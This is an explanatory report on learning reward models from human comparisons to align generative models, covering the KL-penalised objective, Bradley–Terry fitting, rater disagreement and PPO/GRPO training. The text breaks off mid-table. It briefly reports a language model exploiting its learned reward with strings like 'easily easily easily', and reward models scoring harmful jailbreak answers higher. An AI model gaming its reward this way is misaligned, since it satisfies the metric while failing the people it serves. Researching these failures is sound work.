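# Learning Reward Functions from Human and Automated Preferences to Align Generative Models

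## Why generative models are trained toward a reward

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or video after training on a large collection of examples. This training teaches the model to imitate the examples, but people often want something else, such as a correct answer or a picture that shows what they asked for. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, in which they build a reward function and adjust the model so that its outputs score higher. A reward function is a rule that gives each output for a given prompt a number meant to measure how good it is. The rule is usually a neural network, called a reward model, which developers fit to people's judgements.

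### Two families of model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, illustrates training with a sentence that begins "The quick brown fox". Training adjusts the network to make "jumps" more probable after those words, then does the same for "over", and so on through the text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. That number is tiny (about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ for nine tokens if all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely), so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the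 text, and training maximises it. Anyone who can read a language model's output probabilities can therefore compute exactly how probable any given answer is.

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise of a known strength to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise. A network that does this well also gives, up to a scale factor, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. This direction is usually called the score, but this report calls it the denoising gradient because "score" can also mean a rating. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the text prompt as an extra input to the network. Flow models are similar, but their networks predict a velocity that carries noise toward data, and the program follows it in small steps. The usual diffusion loss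 is a weighted version of a bound on the log-likelihood, so training on it also fits the model to the data. The probability of a finished image is much harder to compute than the probability of a sentence.

### What likelihood leaves out

Ordinary supervised training fits a model to data by minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the first distribution to their probability under the second. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because the average is over the data, training heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people wrote,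 including bad writing.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three problems with training a model to maximize likelihood. Likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It rewards the model for placing probability on poor demonstrations as much as on good ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can go wrong when it has to continue its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Even harmless imitation can be useless. Patel notes that a model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions.

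Developers can partly fix this by hiring people to write good answers and continuing the same next-token training on those, which is called supervised fine-tuning, but the gains from imitation are limited. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. A perfect imitator of the posters would be preferred half the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained toward a learned reward 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Length accounts for some of this, because the reward-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference by about five points, but the larger reward-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was still preferred in about 65% of comparisons.

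### A reward that nobody can write down

If imitation falls short, one could try to write the reward by hand, which is easy for a board game but harder for other tasks. Researchers long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. But Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained toward a learned reward to summaries from one trained toward ROUGE. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward must be a function of the robot's sensors. A simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Demonstrations don't always help either, because no one can show a robot with many joints and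 an inhuman shape how to move.

People can recognise the right behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues built on that ability in reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to receive more. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the program trained against those predictions. Its new behaviour then supplied the next clips. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, because the network could score the rest. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers did not know how to write a reward.

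*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces learning from human advice to the 1990s. The scale was new in 2017, and the subject soon changed too, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 human choices were enough: people preferred the result to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people (96% of the time on Reddit posts), though they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. The models had learned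 the reward they were given, but the labels behind it were flawed. The researchers concluded that labellers were probably checking for copying because it is a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues improved the quality of the labels by collecting comparisons in large batches, training the labellers, and monitoring them until they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as researchers agreed with one another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then extended the method from summaries to the wide range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained the fine-tuned model toward that reward. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT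 with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone brought a clear improvement, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues note that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers rather than to human values at large.

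Image models followed within a year. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) generated up to 60 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, and had people mark each one as good or bad. It then trained a reward model on those labels and retrained the generator with more weight on high-reward images. *RealignDiff* (2023) describes the next step, ImageReward, a general-purpose reward model that covers faithfulness to the prompt, malformed bodies, beauty and toxicity. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (October 2023) compared reward-weighted training and reinforcement learning with a method that uses the gradient of the reward.

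### The objective and its optimum

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are museum pieces by now. The quantity that these researchers maximised is not:

expected reward − β × KL(steered model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model before training toward the reward. For InstructGPT, this is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model.

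Korbak and colleagues show why training needs a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, if one output has the highest reward, the best policy is to produce only that output. This happens even with a flawless reward function, and it is a poor result for a model meant to write stories. They concede that for a summary or a translation one might care only about the single best output, but a model that keeps a full distribution also lets its users measure how uncertain it is. Ziegler and colleagues add that a learned reward needs the penalty because the reward model is valid only near the kind of text that people judged. Without the penalty, their model for writing cheerful stories produced strings such as "easily easily easily", which got high scores from the reward model but would not get them from a person.

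A bug in the same project showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt x. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives to an output y, π(y|x) for the steered model's probability, and r(x, y) for the reward. The objective is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of

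r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Since r equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The product in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all outputs, and divide by it:

π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this back turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_tilt). The first term does not depend on the steered model π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π = π_tilt. This tilted distribution is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give the same proof and credit the result to earlier work, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of states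 that an AI agent passes through.

Suppose a prompt invites a common misconception and has three possible answers. Answer A repeats the misconception, B is right but vague, and C is right and clear. Let β be 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

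The fourth column sums to 2.79, which is Z, and dividing by it gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 with a penalty of 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged model. Always answering C gives the full reward of 2, but the penalty is 1.61 nats, so the objective is only 0.39. A smaller β shifts more probability toward high-reward answers. At β = 0.5, answer C gets a probability of 0.80, while at β = 10 the three probabilities hardly change from the original model (0.46, 0.31, 0.23).

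Tilting only reweights answers the reference model can already give. Each extra β of reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by e, about 2.7, but an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula also assumes perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't achieve. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small model with a known reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training samples, their trained model was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

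Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame. Whether or not they are right about that, their interpretation helps separate two reasons a steered model can disappoint. The target may be wrong because the reward did not capture what people wanted, or training may have failed to reach a correct target.

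### The same formula backwards

Take logarithms of the tilted distribution and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log [π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Anyone who knows both distributions and β can recover the reward up to one unknown constant per prompt. In the example, the logarithms of the ratio of tilted to reference probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z, or 1.03. Z is a sum over every possible output, so it can't be computed in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. The recovered reward is therefore enough to rank two answers to the same prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts.

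The missing constant does not affect learning from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how people choose between two outputs, only the difference in reward matters, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same human choices and lead to the same steered model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats this link between rewards and optimal models as the key idea of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

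Steering uses the formula to get a better model from a reward and a reference model. Reward extraction inverts the formula to get a reward from two existing models, without new preference labels. It is related to inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, on the assumption that whoever produced the behaviour was at least approximately pursuing that reward. The inferred reward can then be used to train a new system or evaluate one.

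Extracting a reward relies on the same assumption as that definition, which is easy to miss in the algebra. The rearranged formula gives a number for any two models that assign some probability to the same outputs, even if no one trained either model toward a reward. For example, comparing a model fine-tuned on pirate stories with the original gives a well-defined reward for sounding like a pirate. Whether an extracted reward measures quality depends on what made the two models differ.

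## Fitting a reward function to human comparisons

Developers steer a model toward a reward, which for most open-ended tasks they first estimate from comparisons. A comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better.

### From a rater's choice to a training example

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset of comparisons. For each prompt, taken from real users' conversations with chatbots, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. Three to five raters then independently read the conversation and both answers. Each rater chose one of six options, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked that neither answer was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Raters could search the web to check facts but could not consult a language model.

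The six options correspond to the numbers −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with positive numbers favouring the second answer. The researchers keep the three labels that lie closest together, average them and round the result. If four raters give 2, 2, 3 and −2, for example, the researchers drop the −2, round the average of the rest to 2 and record that the second answer is better. They discard a pair if its three closest labels lie more than two points apart, or if any rater found neither answer valid. Pairs that average to zero stay in the published data, but the reward model does not train on them. The final dataset has 40,476 labelled pairs. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part in the project.

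The instructions given to raters also affect the labels. For programming questions, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was right. They trained a reward model on only the programming comparisons and tested it on JudgeBench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The model picked the correct answer on 54.8% of the coding questions, barely better than guessing, while a model trained only on science and engineering comparisons did so on 66.7%. JudgeBench has just 42 coding pairs, so the gap is five questions, but the two models rank in the same order on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% and 68.5%). The researchers suspect that their style instructions caused the gap, since both benchmarks measure only correctness.

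For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers at once and had them rank them all, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what OpenAI's customers wanted. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids that problem by using votes from Arena, a website where people prompt two anonymous models and choose the better result. Its dataset has 6,858 votes on web pages that the models built. The researchers dropped ties and kept only votes from users who spent one to ten minutes trying out the pages.

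### Why comparisons rather than ratings

Having raters score each answer from 1 to 5 would be simpler than having them compare answers, but people use such scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both scores and comparisons for a study of aesthetic judgement. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. A severe rater's 3 may therefore mean the same as a generous rater's 4. In a comparison, the same person judges both items, so severity cancels out. Comparisons produced moderately more agreement than scores. Each rater's ranking had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.92 with the group's consensus, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

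Scores from careful raters are still useful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained reward models on scores and on comparisons, and the best model of each kind came within 0.3 points of the other on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. A model trained first on scores and then on comparisons did better (93.7, against 92.7 for comparisons alone), probably because scores indicate how good each answer is. A comparison label is the same whether the rater picked the less bad of two poor answers or the better of two excellent ones.

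### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters don't always choose the same answer, so a reward model has to predict probabilities. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7.

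Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. If y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the model currently gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, which implies a probability of 0.73 that a rater chooses A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Each training step changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a vote for B narrows the gap 2.7 times as much as a vote for A widens it. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, these effects cancel at a gap of about 1. If all 100 choose A, the gap keeps growing, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on the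 squared rewards to guarantee a finite solution.

Adding 5 to both rewards gives A 8 and B 7. The gap is still 1, so the probability is still 73% and the loss is the same. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, and they leave the same constant unknown as recovering a reward from two models does. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the rewards to make the average reward of their labellers' written answers zero.

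The basic loss also doesn't account for how strong a preference was, so "slightly better" and "much better" count equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested multiplying each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, and Wang and colleagues used the same loss for their later dataset.

Weak preferences also deserve less weight because they seem less stable over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same answers again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first marked an answer as much better, but only 58.6% of the time where they had marked it as slightly better. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing their models. Discarding weak labels from training may be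 a mistake, however, because Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels still helped their reward model, though less than confident ones.

### The network and its training

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which produces the token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and answer together as input, and developers use the number it outputs at the last token, when it has processed the whole text. The network already contains most of the knowledge of language and facts that the reward model needs, so the comparisons only have to train it to predict what people like.

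Training can be short. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over their comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting if they shuffled all their comparisons together, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons and the network trained on it eight times. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt in a single step. They also chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Size is less of an obstacle now, and Wang and colleagues built their reward model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

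Scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that writes a critique before giving its score. It was more accurate (84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the best ordinary version), but each judgement took more than 100 times as much computation, which is a serious drawback when a training run needs a score for every output.

Some researchers think a single number discards too much of how people judge. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the network four measurements alongside the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal and how closely it matches the prompt's topic. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, model the criteria themselves. One part of their network estimates from the prompt how much weight to give each criterion, so that safety might count heavily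 for a question about poisons. Another part estimates features such as coherence from the prompt and the answer. Both estimates are probability distributions, and the network computes the reward from a sample of each. Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with penalties that keep the distributions close to simple defaults.

Liu and colleagues report that VRM beats existing reward models, but two choices in its training make the result hard to interpret. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so VRM has mostly succeeded at predicting GPT-4's judgments. They also teach the network which criteria matter by using the chosen answer's score on each criterion, as if a high score showed that the criterion had decided the choice. But an answer that scores high on politeness may have been chosen because it was correct.

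### How far raters agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about three-quarters of the time, and agreement has not risen much since. Recent evidence comes from varied tasks. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, asked students to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) used written criteria for judging answers to legal questions. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) had three people compare versions of a model before and after extra training. Some of these projects report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

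| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to customers' prompts | 73% (labellers who made the training data), 77% (a separate group) |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness; harmlessness | 70%; 86% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers | About 80% |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | Answers from versions of one model | Kappa 0.14 |
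| Wang and colleagues | General, science, code and multilingual answers | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same answers, three days later | 68% (each rater with himself or herself) |

The 0.89 mostly reflects the filtering, because Wang and colleagues computed it after removing outlying labels and the pairs on which raters disagreed widely. In the example of the four raters, the labels 2, 2 and 3 count toward this figure and the −2 does not. The weighting also penalises small differences in strength only lightly. The kappa of 0.14 means that the three evaluators hardly agreed about individual prompts, although evaluators can disagree in this way and still favour the same model overall.

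Agreement between raters limits how well any reward model can predict a single rater's label, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair 84% of raters prefer the same answer. Two raters then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the popular answer matches 84% of the labels. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters again agree about 73% of the time, but the best possible model matches only about 73% of the labels. For data like InstructGPT's, then, the limit is between 73% and 84%.

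Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by labellers they had never seen. This put them near the bottom of that range, but most of what they had learned carried over to new people, at least within one group of contractors. Later results on human labels are not obviously better. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding their four measurements raised the best result to 0.84. Part of this large gain may come from information that a stronger model would have picked up without them, because the base models were text encoders like DeBERTa, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

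Wang and colleagues report scores of up to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, each about ten points above the previous best. These benchmarks test whether a reward model ranks a correct answer above a flawed one, so the scores do not measure how well it predicts what a person would choose.

### What one reward represents when raters want different things

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and collecting more labels reduces its effect. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels instead of using one, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. But people also disagree because they want different things, and a majority vote then discards the minority's preferences. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and wrote that it is unclear how to collect feedback on subjective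 values without bias.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the problem as one of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context in most datasets. So is the instruction, if a developer merges comparisons made under different instructions. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families, but 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

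Suppose answer A omits the grant and answer B mentions it. A is worth 1 unit more than B to each of the 80% of students who are richer, and B is worth 10 units more than A to each of the 20% who are poorer. If all students choose the answer that is better for them, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 in favour of A. But B is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per student. Even if the grant were worth 1,000 units to each poorer student, the fitted reward would not change, because each rater still casts one vote.

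Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters see every pair of answers equally often, a reward fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which can differ from the majority's preference. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is how often it wins, averaged over all the answers it could face, so it depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

Suppose the developer adds four clumsier answers that also mention the grant. Richer students rank A first, then B, then the clumsy four, while poorer students rank B first, then the clumsy four, then A. Both groups rank the four equally. A still beats every other answer 80% of the time. B still beats A only 20% of the time but always beats the clumsy answers, so its average win rate is (0.2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.84.

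| Answer | Average win rate, two answers | Average win rate, six answers | Six answers, with 10% of raters misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves the grant out | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: mentions the grant | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Each clumsy mention | (absent) | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The pooled reward now ranks B above A, although nobody's taste has changed and 80% of raters still prefer A. In the last column, some of the richer students, amounting to 10% of all raters, falsely claim that B is worse than the clumsy answers. B falls to 0.76 and A ranks first again. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same weakness.

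Pooling does not always go wrong. They also prove that if the differences between raters behave like random noise, independent and with the same spread for every answer, the pooled reward puts answers in the same order as average benefit. Ordinary inattention may come close to that. The Pell Grant example does not, because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer. However, they prove that for any method that learns only from comparisons, there are some raters for whom it ranks answers differently from average benefit, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares. Including that information would have its own danger, since a method that followed the strongest feelings could end up serving a fanatical minority.

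### The answers raters never see

The four extra answers changed the outcome in the example, but in real datasets missing answers are the greater problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers had written or edited three of the four answers to express different values, such as religious tradition against secular reason, or personal freedom against security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned toward secular reason and personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

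Most developers draw the candidate answers for a comparison at random from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If no rater ever sees a traditional answer, no label can record a liking for one, and the reward model can't learn it however many people take part. They found that standard training methods struggled to learn these preferences even from PRISM, a dataset designed for diversity. Asking a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%, and training on such sets worked better for all the values they tested. (A GPT-4o model classified the answers by their values. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers that the researchers had labelled.)

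They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how a population divides on a question, which they can't do with only one label per pair.

### Keeping the disagreement

One response to hidden context is to train the reward model to predict how much raters would disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single reward for each answer with a distribution of rewards. Depending on the version, the network outputs either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several reward levels. The loss is the negative log probability that a reward drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. A wide distribution here means that people differ, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

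They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and didn't tell the network which half each comparison came from. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data gave a higher reward to the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The predicted reward distributions showed that the data mixed two criteria. In the mean-and-variance version, the text could explain 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

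To use that information, they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's reward distribution, so that an answer many raters would hate gets a low score even if others love it. With the version that uses several reward levels, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4%. This version correctly predicted which answer people found more helpful 66.2% of the time, two points below the ordinary model. The drop in the jailbreak figure came entirely from ranking by the bottom 1%, since without it the same network chose the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

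Another response is to stop pooling different raters' comparisons. Group-aware reward modelling either gives the model the rater's group as an input or trains a separate model for each group, and personalised reward modelling does the same for each person. In the Pell Grant example, this solves the immediate problem because each group's reward is highest for the answer that group prefers. The chatbot then needs information about which group a user belongs to. If it must give everyone the same answer, the developer still needs a rule for weighing the groups against each other, and the comparisons can't provide one.

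The HH-RLHF experiment measures a benefit and a drawback of separating comparisons, though it separates them by instruction rather than by group. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half predicted 72.6% of helpfulness labels correctly, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model. But it scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, more than twice the pooled model's rate.

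Wang and colleagues' results look similar. Their reward model trained on English data scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and the one trained on multilingual data scored 82.4%, but a model trained on both scored only 78.5%. The raters came from two companies, and those who judged the multilingual answers gave milder ratings. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to how strongly long answers affect each model's scores, so the cause may be the raters, the prompts or both.

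Data for personalised rewards is scarce because one person can't label tens of thousands of pairs. Cheng and colleagues train a language model on comparisons from the general public, then on a small set from the target group. This last step can erode what the model learned before. They found that the model kept more of its general ability if they used more varied public comparisons, or if they also trained it to imitate the preferred answers. However, they simulated the groups by having ChatGPT answer as a practitioner in one of four fields, such as business or literature, and assumed that each field would prefer its own answer. Real people are less consistent. If a person repeats only 68% of their choices after three days, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the accuracy ceiling for a reward fitted to that person is between 68% and 80%, by the same arithmetic used above for InstructGPT.

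### The reward as an estimate of what raters would choose

There is another way to read a fitted reward. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater carries an implicit probability distribution p* over outputs, with more probability on the ones he or she likes. Faced with A and B, the rater picks A with probability

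p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with p* in place of the exponential of the reward. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if raters behave this way, and if every pair has some chance of appearing, the loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p*. A reward model then estimates the logarithm of the raters' distribution, up to a constant. They checked this with a simulated rater whose distribution over a line had two peaks. After training on 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered both peaks.

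In the earlier worked example, the three answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2, so p* gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The steered model at β = 1 gave them 18%, 29% and 53%, because steering multiplies the rater's distribution, p*, by the reference model's. A developer who wants p* itself can skip the reward model. Dumoulin and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of a generative model's own probability and fit that model directly to the comparisons. The model's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the additive constant that the comparisons leave undetermined.

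This interpretation requires all the raters to share one p*, but the students in the Pell Grant example do not. They prefer A to B 80% of the time, and they also prefer A to each clumsy answer 80% of the time. Under a single p*, B and a clumsy answer would then be equally probable, and raters comparing them would choose each half the time, yet every student prefers B. Training on those labels still produces a reward for each answer, but the distribution those rewards imply matches neither group's.

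## Steering a language model with a learned reward

A reward model can score any answer, but the scores alone do not change what the language model writes. Developers aim for the tilted distribution, which they can only approximate for a real language model. To do so, they can train the language model by reinforcement learning, use the reward to choose among the outputs of an unchanged model, or skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

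### Reinforcement learning

In each round of training, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The program then subtracts a KL penalty from each score, which for an answer y to a prompt x is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2 and is about 150 times as probable under the current model as under the reference model. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.5 and the final score is about 1.5. The program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, then starts the next round with the adjusted model.

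If every score in a batch is positive, an update that uses the raw scores pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones. These errors cancel out over many samples, but each update is noisy, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that this noise can make training unstable. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each score and call the difference the advantage. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

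Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns its baseline using a second network, the value model. This network predicts the final score from the prompt and the answer so far. PPO also limits how far each update can go. For every token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it, and ignores any gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band. If the band is 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more probable than before.

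The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the language model, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually gives a score only at the last one. PPO must coordinate four networks (the language model, value model, reward model and reference model), a setup that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as brittle.

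*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. In the form that *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) gives, the advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

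Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which average 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
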